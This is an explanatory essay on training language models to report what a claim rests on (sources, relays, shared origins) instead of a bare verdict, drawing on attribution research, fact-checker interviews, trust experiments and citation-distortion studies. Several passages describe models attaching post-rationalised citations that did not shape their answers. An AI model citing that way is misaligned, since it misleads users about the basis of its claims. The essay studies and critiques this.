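# Training language models to report what a claim rests on instead of a verdict

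## What does a claim rest on, and what does a verdict leave out?

People often ask language models whether a claim is true. The model usually replies with a verdict, a judgement that the claim is true, false or likely, without giving the grounds for it. It could instead report what the claim rests on: the sources behind it, the inferences from those sources to the claim, and any origin shared by sources that appear separate. Researchers have studied parts of this task under the names attribution, provenance and citation faithfulness. Their vocabularies overlap and sometimes conflict, so a small example helps define the terms.

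In an invented case, a drug company tests a new migraine drug on 300 adults for twelve weeks. Patients on the drug average four migraine days a month, and patients on a placebo average eight. The company writes a trial report, and its press office condenses the report into a press release. Journalists at three news sites each rewrite the release in different words and report that the drug halves migraine days. None of them looks at the trial report. A university hospital with no tie to the company runs its own twelve-week trial on 200 other adults and finds about the same difference. It publishes the result in a journal, but the journalists never mention it.

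The case can be drawn as a graph with two branches. One runs from the company's trial to the press release, then splits into three arrows, one for each article. The other runs from the hospital's trial to the journal paper. Both branches end at the claim that the drug halves migraine days, so the six texts rest on only two trials.

Suppose a user now asks a model whether the drug halves migraine days. The model might answer "Probably true." Or it might answer like this:

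> Two separate trials support this. A company trial of 300 adults found four migraine days a month on the drug, against eight on a placebo. A university hospital found about the same in its own trial of 200 adults. Three news articles also report the company's result, but they rewrite its press release and add no evidence. Both trials lasted twelve weeks and included only adults, so they don't support claims about longer use or about children.

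The two answers are consistent, but the verdict could still be "probably true" if the hospital had never run its trial, or if thirty journalists had rewritten the release instead of three. A user who has only the verdict can't tell which study to check first, or how much support the claim would still have if the company withdrew its results.

### Roots, relays and shared origins

To be traced, a claim has to make sense on its own. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, require a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was said. "He was 25 years old" fails because nobody can check it without knowing who "he" is and which moment the speaker means. "It halves them" fails for the same reason, but would pass if the drug's name replaced "it" and "migraine days" replaced "them".

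A source is anything one can cite to support a claim, such as a document or a dataset. The two trials are roots, which are original observations that do not derive from any other source in the graph. The press release and the three articles are relays, since each repeats an earlier report without adding evidence. A report's lineage is the path to it from a root. For each article, that path runs from the company's trial through the trial report and the press release. The company's trial is also a shared origin, because three apparently separate articles derive from it.

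An inference is a step from what a source states to something it does not state. The trials cover adults over twelve weeks, but the headline "the drug halves migraine days" has no such limits, so anyone who accepts it has generalised from the trials. Many inferences are harmless. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album, and a reader can subtract to find that he was 25 when it came out. A claim's dependency chain consists of its sources and inferences, traced back to the roots, and is usually a branching graph despite the name.

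Medical reviewers have long had a rule for cases like the migraine drug. A systematic review gathers every study on a question. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook that guides such reviews, makes the study the unit of interest, not the report. Reviewers must link reports of the same study and not count them as separate studies. This can take what the chapter calls "detective work", because reports of one trial may not cite each other, may share no authors and may even disagree about the results. Reviewers compare trial registration numbers, sponsors, locations, doses, dates and numbers of participants. They also keep the secondary reports, since these can still hold details about how the researchers ran the study.

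Newspaper readers have less to go on. Hamborg, Meschenmoser and colleagues (2019), in *NewsDeps*, point out that news articles lack the citations of scientific papers and rarely send readers to further sources. The wording doesn't settle the matter either. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, keep four properties apart: whether two texts are similar, whether one derives from the other, whether their authors gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true. The three migraine articles may have hardly a sentence in common and still depend wholly on one release. Two outlets may also agree to publish the same falsehood without copying each other, in which case the texts look independent and are not. And two honest, independent trials can both be wrong. (Metales and colleagues use "chain" more narrowly, for a cluster of near-identical articles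 that their software links together. They are explicit that such a cluster is not a lineage.)

The last of their four properties needs emphasis because it is easy to assume that a claim with a traceable chain is true. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes news stories from datasets and links its statements to the underlying evidence as it writes. An automated check could trace 93% of the visible claims in its stories, compared with 25% in articles by human journalists, who seldom publish their code. The paper treats this as a difference in how many claims come with a checkable trail, not in how many are correct. A false claim also has a dependency chain, and an accurate report of that chain may be the quickest way to find the error.

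### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. Software picks a token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training so that the model predicts a huge collection of text well.

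Training leaves a good deal of factual information in a model's weights, and researchers call this information parametric memory. It normally has no label showing which document a fact came from. If the three migraine articles were in the training text, the model may later claim that the drug halves migraine days, but that process doesn't supply the names of the news sites or identify the trial behind the articles.

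In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches passages when a question is asked, and the system places them in the model's input, also called its context, before the model writes. The model can then cite a passage by its number or title. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes some systems that instead write the answer first and look for citations afterwards, so the citations cannot reflect how the answer came about. In systems where the model sees the documents first and writes the answer and citations together, the citations can do so, but they may not, because the model can still draw on its weights.

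The difference matters when a model's output becomes a source for someone else. Forethought's *Design Sketches*, a set of proposals for tools to help people judge what to believe, suggests that retrieval makes it easy to trace a claim back through a model's answer. Without retrieval, tracing may depend on the model's design and on help from the company that runs it.

### Origin, support and reliance

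"What the claim rests on" can now mean any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A claim's origin is who first made it and who then passed it on. That history would be the same if no language model existed. *Who said it, and Why?* (Zhang, Ives and Roth, 2020) formally defines origin as a graph of statements and their influence on one another.

Support is the relation in which the text of a source backs the claim. Rashkin and colleagues test for it by asking whether a reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. They decline to judge whether s is true, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this relation corroborative attribution and list three standards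 for it, from strict to loose: the source contains the exact words, the statement is a fair paraphrase of the source, or the statement follows logically from it. None of these depends on the model. If a different model had written the same sentence, the same sources would support it. ("Corroborative" is an unlucky word here, given that Metales and colleagues use "corroboration" for the truth of the claim.)

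To test for support at scale, researchers mostly use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. This is difficult because the answer can depend on what the reader already knows. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the statement follows only for someone who knows that these three films make up the trilogy. Citing an exact passage doesn't guarantee support either. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) presents a system that summarises several documents and links every sentence of the summary to an exact passage in a source. The paper still lists ways the support can fail. For instance, the system may misread the passage or merge two claims that differ slightly.

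Reliance means that a source causally influenced what the model wrote. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution and define it for training data. A document contributed to an output to the extent that a model trained without it would behave differently. One version of their test compares the meaning of the outputs. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document from the training data changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the original answer no longer follows from the new one. If the answer changes to 3,475,000 metres, the document did not contribute, because the two answers mean the same thing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to documents in the model's input, where testing takes much less compute because one can delete a passage and run the model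 again without retraining it.

In the migraine case, the three can easily occur separately. Suppose the model produces the claim from parametric memory, having learned it from the news articles, and then cites the hospital's journal paper because the paper agrees. The paper supports the claim, but the model did not rely on it, and the claim in the news did not come from it either. Suppose instead that the model has the company's trial report in its input, misreads it, and writes that the drug cures half of all patients. The model relied on the report, but the report does not support the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of error to show why reliance is worth measuring separately. A search for supporting text might find nothing, while a search for influence would find the passage that the model misread.

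A claim can also originate in a source that does not support it. If the press release had described only the patients who responded best, the three articles would still derive from it, but its text would not support their headline. A citation can also satisfy both support and reliance while hiding the claim's origin. A model that takes the claim from one of the news articles and cites that article has cited correctly and honestly, but its user learns nothing about the press release or the trial. Most research on citations goes only one step back from the answer, to the cited source.

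Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one that meets conditions of both support and reliance. The system must have retrieved the cited document, and the document must support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. A citation is post-rationalised if it supports the claim but the model attached it to an answer produced without it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that gives the same answer. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) write in *Cited but Unused* that a citation conveys both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. An entailment model checks only whether the passage supports the statement.

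Philosophers had already studied the same distinction in people. They call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* covers a long dispute over what it consists in. In a case that Keith Lehrer devised in 1971, a lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because fortune-telling cards indicate it. He later finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence and sees that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, while Alvin Goldman thought it could not if the cards alone determine his belief. A model with a post-rationalised citation is in roughly the lawyer's position. A user who only wants to check the claim can read the cited paper, but one who wants to know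 whether the model would change its answer if the paper were retracted needs to know whether the model relied on it.

Causal influence is not enough either. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man sees Sylvia, drops his tea in surprise, scalds his leg and believes that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not evidence for it. Similarly, Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing influence in language models can single out training documents whose content is unrelated to the output. This is a good reason to require both support and reliance.

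### Training and judging

Developers can change how a model answers by training it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with well-cited answers, which adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Worledge and colleagues describe a system that used both methods, GopherCite, which backs its answers with quotations from web pages. Its developers fine-tuned a model on answers that people had rated highly and then applied reinforcement learning with rewards based on human preferences.

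In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks the output against something it can test, rather than from people. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes search agents trained with a reward for correct answers. Training does not directly encourage anything the reward does not measure. In the migraine case, a reward for correct verdicts rewards the model for answering "probably true", regardless of what it reports about the trials.

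Language models also serve as judges. A judge receives a claim or another model's answer, often with some evidence, and returns a verdict, which is a score or a decision. Metales and colleagues, for example, showed four models a claim either alone or with up to ten news reports repeating it, and had them answer "True" or "False". Such a verdict does not show how the model weighed the reports. It can hide over-counting, the mistake of treating reports with a shared origin as independent evidence. A judge over-counts if each of the three articles makes it more confident that the migraine drug works, when all three are based on the same 300 patients.

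## Why ask a model for the chain instead of a verdict?

The longer answer about the migraine drug takes more work to produce and more time to read than "Probably true." Supporters of such answers think they are worth the effort because people can check them, revise them and share them with others who disagree, and because developers can train models on them. These are separate arguments, and each has exceptions.

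### What fact-checkers ask for and what Forethought proposes

Professional fact-checkers already publish grounds with their verdicts. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents about their methods and the AI tools they use. The fact-checkers look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the person who first made the claim. One avoids citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". They also describe their steps in enough detail for a reader to repeat them, including which database to open and which page to turn to.

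Fact-checkers wanted automated tools to show their search terms, their sources, the reasons for choosing those sources and the reasons for any doubt. Confidence scores alone didn't help much. One fact-checker asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another said a score alone would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome one that came with a reason, such as a key report coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted.

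The fact-checkers weren't asking to abolish verdicts, and two of them valued labels such as "half-true" because readers understand them instantly. One of the two also thought that labels oversimplify reality. Another fact-checker writes summaries as a list of arguments that ends in a grade. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, some fact-checkers publish everything they found and let readers decide.

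Forethought wants to make this kind of record available for any claim on the internet. In its December 2025 sketch of "provenance tracing", a reader who hovers over a claim sees a tree of the citations, original data and assumptions behind it, or a one-screen digest of why it seems reliable or contested. Software would first break documents into single claims and tag each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would then follow explicit citations backwards and estimate unstated connections. Another program would score the reliability of sources, look for circular citations and adjust for conflicts of interest. A public database would store the results for others to reuse and dispute.

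Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but it expects trouble with cost and with errors that accumulate when models work on other models' output. It also expects that the system may be useful only once it is large. It suggests that people could treat AI answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make answers traceable.

### Checking a claim

A user who wants to check "Probably true" has to find the trials, read them and weigh them, which is the job the model was supposed to do. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) argues for citations on the same basis, since readers often can't verify a text without knowing its source. Asking a second model doesn't help much, because this adds another verdict without grounds, and both models may have learned the claim from the same three articles.

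Asking for the chain doesn't help with every claim. Anyone can redo a short multiplication faster than they can trace a source for it. A chain of textbooks leading back to Euclid would show who proved that there are infinitely many primes, but not why it is true. The proof shows why, and a reader can check each step, but it consists of inferences, with no observations at its root. Many documents state common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody needs to know which came first.

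For claims like these, a verdict or a proof is the better answer. But a model shouldn't skip the search just because a claim is familiar. One of the fact-checkers said a failure to find evidence can be worth publishing, because it may show readers that a common myth has no good data behind it.

A chain lets people check one link at a time. Someone who has the company's press release and its trial report can compare them without knowing anything about the hospital's trial, while a statistician checks the hospital's analysis. If one link fails, people know where the problem is.

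Asking for a chain takes more time and money than asking for a verdict, and more links mean more chances for error. If a model gets each link right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole chain of five links right about 77% of the time and a chain of ten about 60%. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which checks every sentence for misleading rhetoric, might use 3 million tokens for an hour of reading. At late 2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds, which is too much for most casual reading but reasonable for a text that thousands of people will read.

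But readers don't have to go through everything. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) tested a display that puts the most useful evidence first. Participants read an average of 2.48 sentences before deciding about a claim, and they verified it successfully 94% of the time. When a model had selected the sentences but not ranked them this way, participants read 3.85 on average and succeeded 74% of the time. A list of sentences is simpler than a branching chain, so ranking may save readers less work with chains.

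### Revising it later

If the company retracts its migraine trial, a user with the chain can see that the press release and the three articles relied on that trial and that the hospital's trial is unaffected. For this to work, the chain has to record how its sources combine. Each migraine trial gives the claim some support on its own. But George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out depends on both his birth date and the release date, so an error in either one undermines the conclusion. A plain list of sources wouldn't show this difference.

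The harder problem is that tracing has to stop somewhere. If the model stops at the press release, its user won't notice when the company retracts the trial behind the release. Even the trial report depends on patients counting their migraine days and staff recording the counts. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut start from the idea that all empirical knowledge rests on observations, most of which people get second-hand. They think someone's word is enough when little is at stake, and that higher stakes call for more confirmation.

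No single rule seems to fix the stopping point for every claim, but a model can mark where it stopped and why, such as because it reached the original data, met a paywall or ran out of time. Paywalls and missing documents will often determine where it stops. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that follows citations one step beyond the cited paper. They looked up by hand the references that their software couldn't find, and still covered only 74.5% of them.

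### Labelling it for training

Training and testing both need labels. Someone can label the claim "this press release derives from that trial report" by checking the two documents and perhaps calling the press office, but nobody can label "the drug halves migraine days" as true or false until the drug's effect is known. Forethought likewise considers provenance "largely objective", though sometimes ambiguous, and expects more disagreement about credibility.

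The strongest objection is that choosing which sources to trace is already a judgement. If a third trial found no benefit from the migraine drug and the model left it out, the chain would mislead even if every link in it were correct. Goldhaber and Sourbut list omitted sources among the bad-faith contributions that an open system would have to handle, but a model can also omit sources by accident. The tool that Kambhamettu and colleagues built draws only on sources that the original answer cites, so any bias in that answer's choice of sources remains.

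A verdict involves the same selection, but the user can't see it. If a model reports its search terms and databases, someone else can at least repeat the search and find the missing trial. Annotators can also label omissions when the set of documents is fixed, because they can read all of them. On the open web, somebody has to decide what a complete chain would contain, which takes knowledge of the field. So it is easier to label individual links without settling the claim than to label whole chains.

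Even the individual links in the chain aren't always easy for a model to classify. When Kambhamettu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort passages from papers, it was largely accurate at separating support from contradiction, but its results were more mixed at telling whether a paper presented its own evidence or cited someone else's.

### Sharing it with people who disagree

Two readers can start with different beliefs and still use the same chain. In Bayesian terms, each multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

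$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose both readers think the results of the two trials are 12 times as probable if the migraine drug works as if it doesn't. One starts at even odds and ends at 12 to 1, or about 92%. The other, a neurologist who has watched similar drugs fail, starts at 1 to 12 and ends at even odds. "Probably true" fits the first reader's conclusion but not the neurologist's. That verdict also depends on the odds the model started from, and she can't correct for those without knowing them.

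Goldhaber and Sourbut want to build this separation into shared infrastructure. Their common record of claims and evidence would contain as few opinions as possible. Trust would be a "late-binding property", meaning each reader, or software the reader chooses, would assess it afterwards.

Most readers don't have a likelihood ratio to hand, though. If a bare chain lists a trial of 300 adults next to a blogger's account of her own headaches, an untrained reader may give them equal weight. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) saw a related problem in *Show me the evidence* when they removed source names from the documents they gave participants. People looked for other signs of quality, and some found a document more credible merely because it contained statistics.

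The best reply is to give up the "instead of" and report the chain together with a qualified verdict. For the migraine drug, with the blogger added, it might look like this:

> The claim is probably true for adults over twelve weeks, since two separate trials agree. If you don't trust the company's trial, the hospital's trial still supports it, though less strongly. The blogger's account adds almost nothing.

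The neurologist may reject some of these judgements, but each is about particular evidence, so she can reject one and keep the rest. A stricter alternative, evaluative AI, gives the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. It leaves more of the weighing to readers, which untrained readers may find difficult.

### What readers do with citations and evidence

All of this assumes that somebody looks at the evidence. Experiments with ordinary citations are discouraging on this point. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw links that a web search had found for the answer, and others saw random links taken from other people's questions.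 (Even the relevant links were post-rationalised, since the search came after the answer.)

Citations raised trust, but five citations did not raise it significantly more than one. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with no links. They could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%. Those who checked reported less trust, although the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or distrust made them check. When participants checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

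*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which a representative sample of 4,927 US adults saw answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Ding and colleagues did find a difference, possibly because a random link from someone else's question is easier to recognise as irrelevant than an invented link on the right topic.

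In both experiments, then, people took citations as a sign of quality without doing much to check them. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect that most people usually won't trace sources. They hope that AI assistants will do it for them, and that writers who know this will be more careful. That is plausible, but the case for chains then depends on checkers other than the reader.

People look at evidence much more often when it is in front of them. In a 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. They saw an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the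 AI's verdict or call for more research.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite found that 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside pages. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Explanations partly replaced the evidence, since 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with them.

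Participants accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with a verdict alone. In a small pilot, the first three testers had to decide whether claims were true. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdicts and explanations, so they may have preferred to judge the evidence themselves. The researchers changed the question to get people to pay attention to the AI.

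Some evidence suggests that retrieved passages are a safer aid to readers than a model's own explanations. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found this, in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing. It also summarises a study in which fact checks written by a language model didn't improve readers' judgement of headlines, and even an "unsure" answer affected that judgement.

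This is a reason to be wary of qualified verdicts, and Li and Aral report another. When they highlighted text to show how confident the AI was, people trusted the answer less, even where the highlighting showed high confidence. A qualification may therefore change how much people trust an answer without helping them judge which parts deserve trust.

The system in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a display of links. It breaks a model's answer and the source papers into single claims and matches them. The reader sees which claims in the answer have a counterpart in the papers, which seem unsupported, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. The study tested the system on 26 researchers at NASA and compared it with an interface that worked like an ordinary cited answer, where clicking on a sentence brings up the source text.

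Each researcher edited two drafts by a language model, one with each interface. The first draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against likely criticism from reviewers. After using PaperTrail, the researchers rated their trust in the model at 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 after the ordinary interface. But they kept just as much of the model's text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this reliance, meaning a person's use of the model's text and not a model's use of a source, and measured it as

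$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

where $x$ is the draft, $y$ is the researcher's final version, and the edits are the smallest number of words one must add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The bars give the number of words in each version, ignoring common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that nothing changed. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a significant difference.

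Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface distracted people from editing. They also think its openness may have made the whole system seem more trustworthy, or may have reassured some users and alarmed others. The study conditions didn't help, because participants had about 20 minutes per task and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. Participants also rated it less usable than the ordinary interface. One wrote that the time limit made them rely more on the AI and check less.

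The measure also has a weakness, because someone who checks a draft carefully, finds it sound and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never checked. The study didn't grade the edited texts for accuracy, so it can't show whether the lower trust was deserved or whether either interface led to better work.

Kambhamettu and colleagues gave 15 graduate and medical students ten minutes to review the evidence for a claim, as if preparing to explain it to a colleague, and then had them rewrite the claim from memory. Each student did this for one claim with the researchers' citation tool and for a different claim with a chatbot loaded with the same papers. In the citation tool, students could open a citation, see the passages for and against the claim, and continue to the papers that those passages cited. A grader who didn't know which tool a student had used gave the rewritten claims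 an average of 4.00 with the citation tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. The claims students rewrote after using the citation tool were also more specific and more faithful to the evidence.

Twelve of the 15 went on to the sources of the cited papers, which is much more tracing than Ding and colleagues saw. But these students were used to reading research, and their whole assignment was to examine the evidence, while the NASA researchers had a draft to finish.

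## How do claims lose touch with their evidence as they are repeated?

Readers and language models that trace a claim back to its evidence depend on the citations that earlier writers left. Researchers have checked where such citations lead by choosing one claim, collecting the documents that make it and following every citation given for it. For the claims they chose, many chains of citations never reach any data. Others reach data, but later writers had exaggerated the findings or ignored the studies that disagreed.

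### Counting citation paths

Such a search produces a claim-level citation graph. Each document is a node, and an arrow runs from one document to another if the first cites the second in support of the claim. Researchers leave out citations for other purposes, such as crediting a statistical method. The arrows point from later documents to earlier ones, the reverse of the migraine graph, where they ran from the trials to the claim.

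A document with no outgoing arrow is an endpoint. If it holds original data on the claim, it is a root. Some endpoints make the claim without data or a citation. Others don't contain the claim, and a citation to one of these is a dead end. Some documents are also impossible to obtain.

A citation path is a sequence of one or more citations that leads from one document to another. Suppose a textbook (A) cites a review article (B) for the claim that the migraine drug halves migraine days, and the review cites the hospital's journal paper (C). These two citations form three paths: A→B, B→C and A→B→C.

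In a slightly larger graph, the review cites the hospital's paper and also a treatment guideline that is a dead end because it never mentions the drug. Three research papers cite the review. These five citations form 11 paths, of which four end at the hospital's data, four end at the guideline and three stop at the review. If a textbook then cites all three research papers, there are eight citations and 23 paths. The textbook has more than doubled the number of paths without adding any data. Each of its citations extends every path that already led out of the paper it cites, so path counts can become enormous while the evidence stays the same.

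### A belief about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, applied this method to a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. At least 200 journal articles had stated this belief, and it had guided research and treatment trials.

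Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical database PubMed and went through 766 papers on muscle disease and the protein or its precursors. He found 242 that addressed the belief, and copied out each statement about it and the citations given for it. He then sorted the papers into those with data from patients' muscle, reviews, experiments on animals or cells, and others. He also marked each of the 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data from patients.

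Ten papers had such data. Four supported the belief, all from one laboratory. Two of these probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, which is the kind of shared origin that Cochrane reviewers look for. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. Twenty-eight had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres.

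The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, and the six critical papers received 6%. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The bias seems to have been against the findings rather than the researchers, because the laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. Its researchers never cited one of those two again, although they made 104 citations about β amyloid to other papers with data.

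His second term is amplification, the growth of a belief through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. By 2007 the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths, though nobody had published a refutation of the critical data. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. The 777-fold growth is partly arithmetic, as the migraine textbook shows, so the concentration of paths in four reviews is probably more informative.

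Greenberg also found hypotheses that came to be stated as fact through citation alone, which he calls citation transmutation. One of the laboratory's papers proposed that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated outright that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this point about timing were to papers that didn't address it.

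Citation diversion is a related distortion in which an author cites a finding but changes its meaning. One of the critical papers found neither the protein nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" of the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the belief. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths supporting the belief.

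Greenberg then simulated a literature without citation bias. Wherever a paper had stated the belief, he added citations to comparable critical papers available at the time. He ranked the papers by authority, using a measure similar to those search engines use for web pages. In the real network, the ten most authoritative papers all supported the belief. In the simulated one, five of the six neglected papers also ranked as authorities. This is some evidence that selective citation made the ranking one-sided, but the ranking is based on citations, so adding citations was likely to change it. The simulation can't show what researchers would have believed if they had read the critical papers.

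This can happen without dishonesty. No review article mentioned the critical data, so many authors may not have known about them. A laboratory that finds nothing unusual in a biopsy also has little reason to keep writing about it. Repeating an accepted claim helps researchers get published and funded. Greenberg examined nine successful grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health that relied on the belief, and found citation bias or an invented fact in eight.

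### How typical is it?

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes a similar analysis of 51 studies of an operation that removes tumours after bowel cancer has spread to the lungs. The only study with a comparison group, a small one that cast doubt on whether the operation helped, received two citations. Fourteen of the 51 studies cited a case report inside a 1944 lecture on progress in chest surgery. The lecture's title gives no indication that it covers the operation, so a literature search wouldn't find it, and Treasure concludes that authors must have passed the reference on to one another. He is a surgeon who had publicly challenged the operation, and a randomised trial of it was still recruiting when he wrote.

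Copied mistakes give more direct evidence of such borrowing. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a well-known book that misquoted the title of a paper. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the paper, 34 made the same error. Someone can copy a reference and still read the paper, so this doesn't show how many of the 34 authors had not read it.

Distortions also seem to build on each other. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) uses an automated measure to score how faithfully citing sentences report the papers they cite, based on 13 million pairs of a citing sentence and a sentence from the cited paper. When a paper misreported an original finding, later papers that cited both it and the original were also less faithful to the original.

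Citation bias as strong as Greenberg's may be unusual, though. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) examined 36 articles on whether chlorinated pools cause childhood asthma. There were 570 cases in which one article could have cited an earlier one, and 191 in which it did. Articles that concluded in favour of a link received 42% of their possible citations, against 32% for articles that concluded against it, but the difference was not robust. Other factors mattered more. The odds of a citation were about five times as high if the two articles shared an author, and nearly six times as high if the cited study was large rather than small.

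Greenberg's comparison of 94% with 6% doesn't adjust for such factors. Self-citation could explain part of the difference, but it can't easily explain why a laboratory would ignore its own critical results.

### Irrigation's 40% and 70%

The largest of these studies, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025), traced the claims that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Many papers on water give these numbers in their opening lines. The World Bank has used the 70% figure to argue for moving water from farms to cities and industry, and at least one land-surface model uses it as an input.

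Puy and colleagues searched the full text of publications for the relevant words appearing within 25 words of each other, then checked each result for the claim. When a document cited a source for the number, they added the source and checked it too. This gave them 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024, 768 about food and 2,925 about water.

About 30% of the documents in each network were endpoints, which makes it look as if many researchers had reached the figures independently. Only about 1.5% of those endpoints held supporting data, or roughly three documents for food and 13 for water. One of the endpoints without supporting data was a United Nations report on water and energy. At least six documents cited it directly for the 40% figure, which it doesn't contain.

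The earliest data source for the 40% figure was a book by the hydrologist L'vovich, who had estimated that irrigation would need to supply 40% of the world's *grain* in the year 2000. This was a projection, and it didn't cover other crops. Only one document in the network cites the book. The most cited source for both figures is Aquastat, a database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The share of citations that lead to data is well above 1.5% because Aquastat does contain data.

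Puy and colleagues report that 40% of citation paths for food lead to dead ends and another 40% to documents that state the figure without data or a source. For water, each share is 30%. However, the formula in their methods section counts documents, not paths. It calculates the first share by dividing the number of documents from which one can reach a dead end by the number of documents in the network, and the second in the same way.

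In the migraine graph, with the textbook included, five of the seven documents can reach the guideline, and the same five can reach the hospital's data. A document can therefore count towards the unsupported share even if it also has a route to evidence, and one that leads to both kinds of unsupported endpoint would count twice in the total. The overlap may be small, since both irrigation networks have fewer citations than documents. Another 11% of paths led to documents that the researchers couldn't obtain, so the true share could be higher. The general finding still seems sound, but the figure of "60 to 80% of paths" is only approximate.

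They also gave each document an amplification index, which they describe as the number of paths of more than one citation that start from it and don't end in data. By that description, the migraine textbook would score 6. Their formula leaves out only direct citations to data, so it would give the textbook 12. The averages were 1.3 for food and 1.8 for water, but a few documents scored far higher. One gave 23 citations for the 70% figure, and none of the 39 paths that started from it reached data.

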